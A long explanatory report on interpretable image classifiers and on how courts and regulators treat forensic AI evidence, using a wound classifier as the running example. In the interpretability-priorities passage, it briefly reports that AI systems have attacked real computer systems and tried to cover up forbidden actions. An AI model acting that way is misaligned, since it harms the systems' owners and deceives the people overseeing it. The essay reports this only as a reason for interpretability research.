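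She also gives a general reason to expect this. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls this group of models a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Rudin suspects that large sets are common but doesn't prove it. A developer still has to find the understandable model, which she concedes can take a lot of computing and expert time.

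None of this carries over directly to photographs. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She claims only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Her main example is a network that she helped to design.

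### Likeness to stored patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It begins like an ordinary convolutional network and turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers. The network also stores ten prototypes per class, each of which is the list from one cell of a training picture. For every prototype, it measures the distance d to each of the 49 cells and converts it into a similarity score:

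s = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores and multiplies it by a weight for each class, then adds up the results for all the prototypes. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 for the head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

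Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network so that each picture has a cell close to a prototype of its own class and no cell close to those of other classes. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of its class, so the developer can show where the prototype came from. The third adjusts the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero. The score for each class then depends mostly on how closely the bird resembles that class's prototypes, and much less on its resemblance to those of other classes.

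Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary versions of the same networks on photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to show only the bird.

| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

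Rudin's claim holds up reasonably well here, although the ordinary ResNets have a clear lead. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%. On uncropped photographs, three individual ProtoPNets scored 72.7% to 75.7% and their combination reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best rival that Chen and colleagues list. The combined model may have up to 6,000 prototypes, more than anyone could keep in mind.

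A classifier for six causes of death would need only 60 prototypes at the same rate, and a pathologist could look through them all before using it on a case. This is an advantage over heatmaps, which each cover only one photograph. If a prototype for drowning showed a piece of the sheet under the body, the pathologist would see it. Chen and colleagues can remove many background prototypes automatically, because the training patches closest to them come from a mixture of classes. But if the sheet appeared only in drowning cases, its patches would all come from one class, and a person would have to spot the prototype.

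A ProtoPNet explanation shows which image patches the network treats as similar, but not why. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the network classifying a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head looks like a prototypical head of that species. Yet the developers gave the network only species labels and never marked any heads. The network compares two patches by the distance between two lists of numbers, and a person looking at them supplies the word "head". The distance may be small because of the shape of the beak, or because of something no person would notice.

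Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this gap between similarity inside the network and similarity to the eye can mislead people. Specially crafted noise distorted ProtoPNet's explanations, and so did the artefacts of JPEG compression. Crafted noise requires an attacker, but compression happens whenever someone saves a photograph as a JPEG, so two forensic institutes with different camera settings could get different matches for wounds that look the same.

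The program also shows the user the match as a heatmap. It stretches the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. As with HiResCAM, a cell can depend on pixels well outside the area shown.

### Named features for a wound

A concept bottleneck model provides the words that a heatmap lacks, because it classifies pictures using features that people named in advance. A first network scores the picture for each feature, and a second model, usually a simple one, predicts the class from those scores alone.

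Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), using 112 features of birds, such as wing colour. An ordinary network identified 82.5% of the birds correctly. The concept model identified about 80% when they trained its two stages together and about 76% when they trained them separately. On knee X-rays, the concept models graded arthritis slightly more accurately than the ordinary network did.

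Here is a sketch of such a model, with invented numbers, for telling gunshot wounds from stab wounds. Each feature score runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and a positive total means "gunshot".

| Feature | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-cut edges | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 |
| Pointed end | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Ring of scraped skin | 0.9 | +3 | +2.7 |
| Powder marks | 0.1 | +4 | +0.4 |
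| Total | | | +2.1 |

The model's answer is "gunshot", and the table shows that the ring is responsible. Suppose the wound is really a stab wound and the supposed ring is only dried skin at its edge. A pathologist could examine the wound, reject the ring and change its score to 0. The total would fall to −0.6 and the answer would become "stabbing". A defence expert could challenge the ring in the same way.

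The pathologist could check most of this model. She could object that the list of features omits something important, or that a weight has the wrong sign. She could compare each score with the wound and redo the sum. Developers could measure how often each score is right on new photographs, using labels from pathologists who have not seen the model's output. Labelling four features in each of the 1,738 stab and gunshot photographs behind *DRDarkNet* would take 6,952 judgements for the training data alone.

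But she could not check how the first network, an ordinary deep one, arrived at 0.9. It might have responded to the tint of a camera used mostly in shooting cases. Researchers would still have to edit the ring out of some photographs and see whether the ring's score fell. The concept model makes that experiment easier to design because each feature has its own score.

The scores can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose there are no powder marks in a photograph of a stab wound or in one of a gunshot wound, and the network scores powder marks at 0.02 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Both scores correctly mean "absent". But if the same small difference appears throughout the collection, the second model can use it to classify the wounds correctly, even though the difference has nothing to do with powder.

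Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can occur even when the first network learns the features without being given the classes. Some of the extra accuracy that Koh and colleagues gained by training both stages together may therefore have come from leakage. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the decimals that can carry leaked information, but it also hides real uncertainty, such as a score of 0.5 for a blurred wound edge. A rounded score can still be wrong, or it can be right because the network used a shortcut.

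Leonelli proposes a similar division of labour for language models, in which the language model only extracts facts from a text and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicitly stated probabilities, draws the conclusion. He admits that translating text into those facts is the most uncertain part of the design, much as the step from pixels to features is for wounds. He also objects that Rudin wrote when developers could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. This objection is weaker for a cause-of-death classifier, since a developer can still choose how to build one.

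### An exact sum for each picture

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele took a different approach in *B-cos Networks* (2022). They kept the heatmap and redesigned the network so that the heatmap would be exact. An ordinary unit in a network computes w · x, the weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit keeps the list of weights at length 1 and shrinks the result when the input does not match the weights:

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) × (w · x)

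The cosine is 1 when x and w point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. B is a number above 1 that controls how much a poor match reduces the output. For example, if B = 2, x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the ordinary sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 3 × 3/5 = 1.8.

For this particular input, the unit does the same as a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). A stack of such units is therefore also linear for a given picture, and a program can multiply all the layers together into a single table of weights:

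f(x) = W(x)x

Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in W(x), and the contributions add up to the class score, apart from any fixed constant. This works like the dog row of the four-pixel classifier, except that the program computes a new table for every photograph. The design also stores each colour value with its complement, so black pixels can contribute. This avoids the problem integrated gradients with a black baseline would have with charred skin.

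Building a model to be interpretable need not reduce its accuracy much. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues reported that a B-cos version of ResNet-50 classified about 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly, the same as the ordinary ResNet-50 to the nearest percentage point.

Even an exact sum can mislead someone who reads it as a prediction of what would happen if the input changed. In the example, the second input number, 4, has a weight of 0 and contributes nothing to the output of 1.8, but replacing it with 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. A pathologist who saw an uncoloured background could wrongly conclude that changing it would make no difference. The only way to find out would be to rerun the network on an altered photograph.

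The table is also far too large to follow. With six values per pixel, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 301,056 weights for each class, and nothing in W(x) explains why the weights have those values. In a choking case, the pathologist would know exactly how many points the neck contributed, but not whether a ligature mark was the reason.

### Reading a network after training

Developers could instead leave an ordinary network as it is and work out what its parts do. One obstacle has been that some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts.

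Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field, himself included, misread such examples. He now thinks this neuron responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline, which cats' faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also responds to V-shaped flames. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, he found that 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main function, but that matters less for image classifiers than the InceptionV1 result. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

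Part of the apparent progress comes from changing the model. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but thezvi warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison using the same model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

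Other studies support parts of his view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

The number of neurons a model uses is a problem even if each one is legible. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open language models by measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest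 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each piece of text, because it has so many more.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises a related objection that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since neurons may do something different in combination. In a wound classifier, a neuron for pointed shapes might be harmless by itself but part of a shortcut when combined with a neuron for a particular background.

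Descriptions of neurons also need tests that they could fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several ways of studying a network's internals can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, as some heatmap methods do. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

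Two leading teams have meanwhile stopped making complete explanation their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) described this change at Google DeepMind. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, but Lindsey also cites urgency. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

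Those priorities come from the needs of companies that build large language models, and a wound classifier is a much smaller model. Judging by Cammarata's image network, researchers might be able to label most of the classifier's neurons. If a neuron seemed to represent a ring of scraped skin, researchers would still have to edit the ring out of photographs and check that the neuron stopped responding.

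## Does a court need an explanation or proof that the method works?

Nobody can yet fully trace how a deep image classifier gets from pixels to an answer. If such a classifier produces evidence in a criminal case, a court could insist on a model that people can follow, or accept proof that the model is usually right. Both approaches have defenders, and the law in the United States and the European Union includes elements of both.

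### A presumption in favour of interpretable models

Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, has worked on this problem with Cynthia Rudin, who also made the technical case for interpretable models. In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), they argue that the government should bear a substantial burden of justifying any black box it uses in a criminal case. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), they propose a presumption in favour of interpretable AI, which strong evidence could overcome. They do not claim that criminal courts should necessarily use AI.

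Their main concern is undetected errors. Criminal justice data is known to contain many mistakes and may reflect racial and economic disparities. Lawyers and judges who cannot follow a model will not notice when a mistake has affected its answer, but they might if the model is interpretable. For example, the three-rule list for predicting rearrest predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three previous offences. A 40-year-old defendant with three offences, whose file wrongly lists four, could see that the extra offence decided the answer and have the file corrected.

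This argument is weaker for photographs. A pathologist can notice that someone has uploaded the wrong picture whether or not the classifier is interpretable. She may not notice that the mortuary's lamps gave the skin a yellow tint, or know whether the tint changed the answer. A model that scored named features would help if the tint had raised the score for a feature she could see was absent, but not if the altered scores looked reasonable.

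Garrett and Rudin also say that courts give up no accuracy by preferring interpretable models, though the evidence for this is stronger for tabular data than for images. The government could still overcome the presumption in favor of interpretable models and use a black box if it proved that no interpretable model came close to the same accuracy.

Some of their claims go too far. Anyone with enough cases with known answers can count a black box's mistakes, contrary to their claim that nobody can assess whether AI brings real benefits without interpretability. They also treat it as the norm that all lawyers, judges and jurors can fully understand the AI, but courts accept ordinary DNA matches even though few jurors could follow the population genetics behind them.

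### Believing an answer without following it

Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) argue in *From understanding to justifying* that courts can treat AI much as people treat a weather forecast, which they plan their day around without understanding the physics behind it. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if they have good grounds for thinking the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm may make occasional mistakes, and nobody has to be able to explain how it reached a particular answer.

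A good accuracy figure alone is not enough. Durán and colleagues look for three kinds of grounds and apply them to software that compares faces or voices.

| Grounds | Examples for faces and voices |
|---|---|
| Technical | Tests of the algorithm itself, of its forensic use and of its performance under the conditions of the case |
| Scientific | Knowledge that faces and voices contain identifying information; established measures and forensic practices |
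| Societal | An emerging scientific consensus; use by trained and certified practitioners |

In voice comparison, for example, a neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers meant to represent the speaker, and a statistical model compares the lists and produces a score. To interpret the score, the expert must first run the system on recordings of known speakers made under conditions like those of the case. Suppose about 50 in every 1,000 pairs from the same speaker get a score close to this one, compared with 1 in every 1,000 pairs from different speakers. The score is then about 50 times more probable if the suspect is the speaker than if someone else is. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

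The expert uses other recordings of known speakers to check how well the system performs under those conditions. If she overlooks a condition that matters, such as background noise, the likelihood ratio may be too high or too low. A defence lawyer can challenge her choice of recordings without understanding the network.

Durán and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough, using a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang as an example. Wu and Zhang trained a network to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Durán and colleagues point out that an expert could easily explain such a classifier by listing the features it used, such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the nose. Most people would still refuse to believe its answers, because no scientific theory connects these features with crime.

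This is a good argument against accepting a classifier just because it comes with an explanation. But it also shows why explanations can be useful. If the photographs of criminals came from a different source than the others, the network could have scored well by recognising the source. An explanation might give researchers their first hint of this, as heatmaps did for the COVID classifiers. Durán and colleagues themselves note that such a cue is easy to miss in the data.

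The societal grounds are the least convincing. Durán and colleagues expect judges and juries to rely on them more than on technical evidence, since few of them can assess a test of a neural network. However, practitioners can agree about a method that nobody has tested properly. People broadly considered forensic evidence infallible for decades, according to *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (Swofford and Champod, 2022). Then, in 2009, the US National Research Council concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty.

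Oh and Jin argue that a reliable model may work quite differently from the phenomenon it predicts. This does little to weaken computational reliabilism in court, because a judge needs to know whether the victim was stabbed and doesn't need the model to mirror how stab wounds form.

### Human examiners are opaque too

Courts already accept conclusions from processes that nobody can inspect. A fingerprint examiner can point to the ridges she compared, but she can't show how her brain turned them into a judgement that two prints match. Swofford and Champod report that fingerprint examiners have traditionally based their conclusions on training and experience rather than statistical measurements, and presented them as opinions.

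Forensic scientists test examiners' accuracy with black-box studies. They give examiners pairs of prints or bullets whose true source the researchers know, and count how often the examiners are wrong. The studies don't assess the examiners' reasoning. In its 2016 review of several forensic methods, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology insisted on this kind of evidence. It wrote that neither experience nor professional practice "can substitute for adequate empirical demonstration of accuracy".

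It would be inconsistent to admit an opaque examiner on the strength of such a study and exclude an opaque program that did better on the same pairs. But the two differ in ways that a single error rate does not capture. A lawyer can ask an examiner why she discounted a smudge, and a poor answer may reveal a mistake, even though people's accounts of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. A program can make mistakes that no trained person would, such as relying on the colour of a sheet. And if every laboratory uses the same program, they will all repeat its mistakes, so a second laboratory's agreement adds little.

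An average error rate may also be wrong for the case at hand. Suppose a classifier mislabels 40 of 1,000 test photographs, or 4%. It mislabels nine of the 900 well-lit photographs and 31 of the 100 badly lit ones. If the photograph in the defendant's case is badly lit, the relevant error rate is 31%, but a jury that hears only the average will think it is 4%.

One remedy is to report the error rate for photographs like the one in the case. This works when only the lighting matters, but the defence can keep adding details. The photograph may be badly lit, show a wound on the neck and come from an unfamiliar camera, and the test may contain only two such photographs, or none. At some point the expert has to judge which differences matter, and an error rate alone doesn't help with that.

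Interpretability helps most here, because a pathologist can check whether a named feature, such as a ring of scraped skin, is present on this particular body, however unusual the photograph. She would still need test results to know how far to trust the model when the ring is there, because a readable rule can still be a bad one. Garrett and Rudin themselves list validation among the basic challenges for AI in criminal justice.

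A defendant can still challenge a black-box program. His lawyer can ask who ran the tests, whether they included cases like his and how often the program failed on them. A defence expert with a working copy of the program can alter the photograph and see whether the answer changes, as Bordt and colleagues recommend. But all of this depends on access, which American courts have argued about for years in cases involving DNA software.

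### DNA software and trade secrets

A DNA sample from a door handle may contain cells from several people. *When algorithms testify* (Primorac, Primorac and Bozhinovski, 2026) describes how *probabilistic genotyping* software deals with such mixtures. The software works out which combinations of genetic profiles could explain the measured pattern, then calculates how probable the pattern is if the suspect contributed to the sample and how probable it is if someone else did instead. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, so probabilities of 0.02 and 0.00002 give a ratio of 1,000. An analyst makes important decisions during this process.

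More than 100 state and federal forensic laboratories have adopted such software, most commonly STRmix and TrueAllele. Primorac and colleagues report that scientists consider the approach promising but not yet well validated outside certain well-defined ranges.

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST). In June 2016, a federal judge took the unusual step of ordering the office to disclose the program's source code. Garrett and Rudin report that several concerns about its accuracy then emerged and that New York discontinued it. In 2019, in *People v. Thompson*, a state judge ruled that relying on FST evidence had been an error and suggested reviewing any convictions that resulted from it. The judge called FST a black box that no independent expert could examine. The ruling also cited estimates that the likelihood of an incorrect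 conclusion was over 50% when a sample contained DNA from four or more people.

Courts have disagreed about TrueAllele. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence must get access to its source code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court took the opposite approach. It acknowledged legitimate concerns that the program was proprietary and that its developer had been involved in many of the validation studies, but it gave more weight to the empirical evidence of reliability and to the method's acceptance among scientists. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court had refused independent scientists access to the same kind of software, reasoning that nobody could sell the program if it were available for free.

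Garrett and Rudin object that the New York court relied on the company's own studies and expected the defence to show a "particularized" need for access. That expectation is a serious problem because a defence expert often cannot say what is wrong with a program before examining it. The FST case supports their criticism, since the concerns emerged after the disclosure order. But a good validation study should also reveal facts such as the estimated error rate for mixtures of four or more people.

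These disputes are mainly about secrecy, although Primorac and colleagues, like the judge in *Thompson*, use the term "black box". Durán and colleagues write that statisticians understand precisely what every parameter in a probabilistic genotyping model represents. Once a defence expert has the code, she can check whether the program calculates what it should. Garrett and Rudin use these cases to argue for interpretable models, but the cases are better evidence for disclosure, which a court could order without requiring anyone to build a different program.

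Disclosure would be less useful for a deep network. Swofford and Champod note that programs based on machine learning are often black boxes even to their developers, whether or not the source code is available. If a court ordered *DRDarkNet* to be disclosed, a defence expert could still look for bugs, find out which nine machines voted and run the program on altered photographs.

The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, combined the two remedies. It would have stopped companies from citing trade secrets to withhold evidence from the defence, and allowed forensic algorithms in criminal cases only after a federal programme had tested them.

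### What Rule 702 asks

In American federal courts, a pathologist who relied on a classifier would testify under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. As National Law Review summarises it, her testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those to the facts of the case. Since 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Before then, many courts had left doubts about these conditions to the jury.

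The conditions build on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court decision from 1993 that made judges responsible for keeping out unreliable expert evidence. According to Primorac and colleagues, a judge considers

- whether anyone can test the method
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- whether its error rate is known
- whether clear standards govern its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

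Some states use the older *Frye* test instead, which concentrates on general acceptance.

None of these factors requires that people can follow each step of the method, so Rule 702 is closer to Durán and colleagues' view than to Garrett and Rudin's. A judge could still ask for an explanation when deciding whether the expert has applied the method properly to the facts of the case. For example, if the victim was burned and the classifier had never been tested on burned bodies, the expert would have to explain why its answer should be reliable in this case.

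A heatmap would not satisfy Rule 702. It contains no error rate, and it looks much the same whether developers have tested the classifier on ten bodies or 10,000. Scientists have reviewed Grad-CAM and many developers use it, but accepting Grad-CAM does not mean accepting every classifier it is used on. If the pathologist testified that the red patch shows the program relied on the ligature mark, she would be giving another expert opinion and would also need evidence that the heatmap was faithful. *DRDarkNet* reports no such evidence.

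The defence could make better use of a heatmap than the prosecution. If it marked the sheet under the body, the defence would have a specific reason to doubt the classifier's answer and could ask for a test with a different sheet. A heatmap that marked the wound would help the prosecution much less, because it could accompany either a right or a wrong answer.

### Machine output without an expert

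Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks American evidence law can mostly handle AI, because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. But he says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). A mortuary technician could similarly upload a photograph, print "stabbing, 97%" and present the printout without knowing how well the program works.

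The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Under the version it published for comment in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet the same four conditions as expert testimony. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq. The American Association for Justice feared the rule would make routine evidence, such as surveillance footage and location data, harder to use. Others worried about the cost of hiring technical experts, and the Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem.

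In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof.

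A draft note to judges accompanies the revised rule and tries to reconcile explanation with validation. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been established. But the party offering the evidence could overcome this by having an expert show how developers trained the system and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The note also tells judges to consider

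- whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the other side have access to it
- whether the other side has been told enough about how and why it works
- whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output

This seems a sensible compromise. It treats the lack of an explanation as a reason for doubt, as Garrett and Rudin do, and lets good evidence of accuracy remove the doubt, as Durán and colleagues would. It also calls for validation in similar circumstances, which addresses the problem of averages. But the note doesn't say how low the error rate has to be, and a judge might reasonably want a lower one for a murder charge than for an insurance dispute.

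A heatmap would not supply the missing explanation, though a developer might argue that it does. The note calls for an explanation of how the method leads to a reliable conclusion, and a heatmap shows at most which areas influenced the score. A faithful heatmap could help the other side learn a little about how the system works, but it would not help with validation, independent testing or access.

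None of this is law. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 to hold the rule back for further study and reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, in June. In October, the committee heard from outside experts in Boston. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write rules for AI.

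Bellin would instead close the gap by extending the hearsay rule, which generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to what an AI "told" them. Some AI evidence would still be admissible, as some hearsay is. The committee doubts that the existing hearsay rule fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal would at least bar the officer's ChatGPT evidence by default. Judges would still have to decide which AI evidence deserves an exception, and for a forensic classifier they would presumably need much the same proof of reliability.

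### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems before and during their use and leaves the admission of evidence mainly to national courts. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in law enforcement, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence while investigating or prosecuting a crime.

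It is unclear whether an autopsy classifier belongs there. It produces evidence rather than evaluating the reliability of other people's evidence, and a forensic institute may not count as a law-enforcement authority or as acting for one. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) also notes that the Act does not treat every AI system used in law enforcement as high-risk.

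If the classifier did count as high-risk, its provider would have to manage its risks, train it on suitable and representative data, document it, make it keep logs, and state its accuracy. The provider would also have to design it so that its users can interpret its output and oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III, and says that companies should not plan on a further extension.

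A heatmap is most likely to help with the duty to make output interpretable. A provider could give users a heatmap with an explanation of what the colours measure and when they mislead. This would not be enough alone, because users also need to know how accurate the system is and where it fails. A heatmap could also work against the duty to allow effective oversight if it made users more willing to accept wrong answers, as it may have done for the radiologists in the study by Senoner and colleagues.

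Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III and applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, explains that the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its developer, and applies even when a human was involved in the decision.

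The Article 86 right has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date in the amended *Article 113*, because Article 86 is not among the exceptions reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before then.

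A heatmap would not satisfy Article 86 either. If a classifier's output of "stabbing" led the police to treat a death as a homicide and arrest someone, a meaningful explanation would tell the suspect that the police used a classifier, what its output was, how much weight they gave it and what other evidence they had. A heatmap that shows a red patch on the wound contains none of that information.

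## What evidence would justify relying on a classifier in a forensic case?

Before relying on a classifier, a forensic institute needs evidence that it gives correct answers on the kinds of cases the institute handles. *Forensic sciences — Part 3* (2025), part of the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 21043, requires institutes to validate their methods, including software, before using them. If somebody else has validated a method, the institute must still verify it at its own facility. *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025) requires methods of interpretation to suit their intended use and recommends that relevant validation studies support them.

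The standard is voluntary, according to *ISO 21043 Standards*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Animal Species and Identity Testing*, a review from December 2025, reported no known accrediting body that assessed laboratories against it. The requirements cover every forensic discipline, so an institute still has to work out what a relevant validation study of a wound classifier would involve.

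### What the tool decides

Swofford and Champod (2021) argue in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* that developers should define an algorithm's purpose before validating it, because otherwise nobody can judge whether it performs well enough. "Identifies the cause of death" would be too broad a purpose for *DRDarkNet*. Its developers tested whether it could name which of six mechanisms caused an injury, given one photograph of an injury that a full autopsy had already shown to be fatal. A pathologist with a newly arrived body doesn't yet know which injury was fatal, or whether the cause is one of the six.

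In the statement of purpose, the institute should also specify when it will use the tool. If a full autopsy follows anyway, the classifier adds little. It could add more where pathologists are scarce and many bodies get no autopsy, but those bodies may differ from the ones in the test, which were all autopsied.

It should also specify the exact version of the program. *DRDarkNet* picks the most accurate of 28 results using the true causes of death. The true cause is unknown for a new body, so the developers would have to choose one combination of classifiers in advance and test that.

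A usable statement might read: "Version 1.3 compares how well a photograph of a single wound, taken in even light, fits a gunshot and a stabbing." A court might have to choose between these two hypotheses. The developers should write down the required performance at the same time, before they have any results that could influence it.

### Testing on new bodies

The training and test sets must contain different bodies, not just different photographs. Photographs of the same wound share the same skin, lighting and background sheet. If there are five photographs per body and a program splits them at random into ten parts for cross-validation, the probability that a test photograph has at least one other photograph of the same body in the training data is about 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. Even with two photographs per body, it is about 90%. The classifier can then do well partly by recognising the body,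 which won't help it in a new case.

*DRDarkNet* does not give the number of bodies in its 4,254 photographs or say whether photographs of the same body were kept together when the data was split. It proposes, as future work, a clear splitting policy to avoid leakage between the training and test data. Such leakage can inflate measured accuracy substantially. The accuracy of Ahmed and Syfullah's hand-sign classifier fell from 96% to 85% when they tested it on people who were not in its training data.

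Counting photographs also makes a test look bigger than it is, because errors on photographs of the same body tend to occur together. A standard correction divides the number of photographs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per body and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same body. With five photographs per body and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 4,254 photographs would carry about as much information as 1,418 independent ones.

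The next step is to test the frozen program at institutes that supplied none of the training data. In their Interpol review of deepfake detectors, van Lierop and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on familiar kinds of images but between 70% and 100% on images from generators absent from the training data. About 20% of the studies tested processed images, mostly compressed or blurred ones. Researchers often overlooked screenshots, which investigators encounter. Nobody knows how much an autopsy classifier's accuracy would drop at a new mortuary, but a good result at the old one is weak evidence that its accuracy would hold.

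Test cases should also be as difficult as real ones. The *DRDarkNet* photographs came from routine work, with varying cameras and lighting, which is a strength of the study. But the developers left out every case in which the autopsy had not settled the cause of death, and those are the cases people are likely to dispute. Testers can't score an answer when nobody knows the truth, but they can look for bodies whose wounds were hard to interpret from the outside until other evidence, such as a bullet on an X-ray, showed what had caused them.

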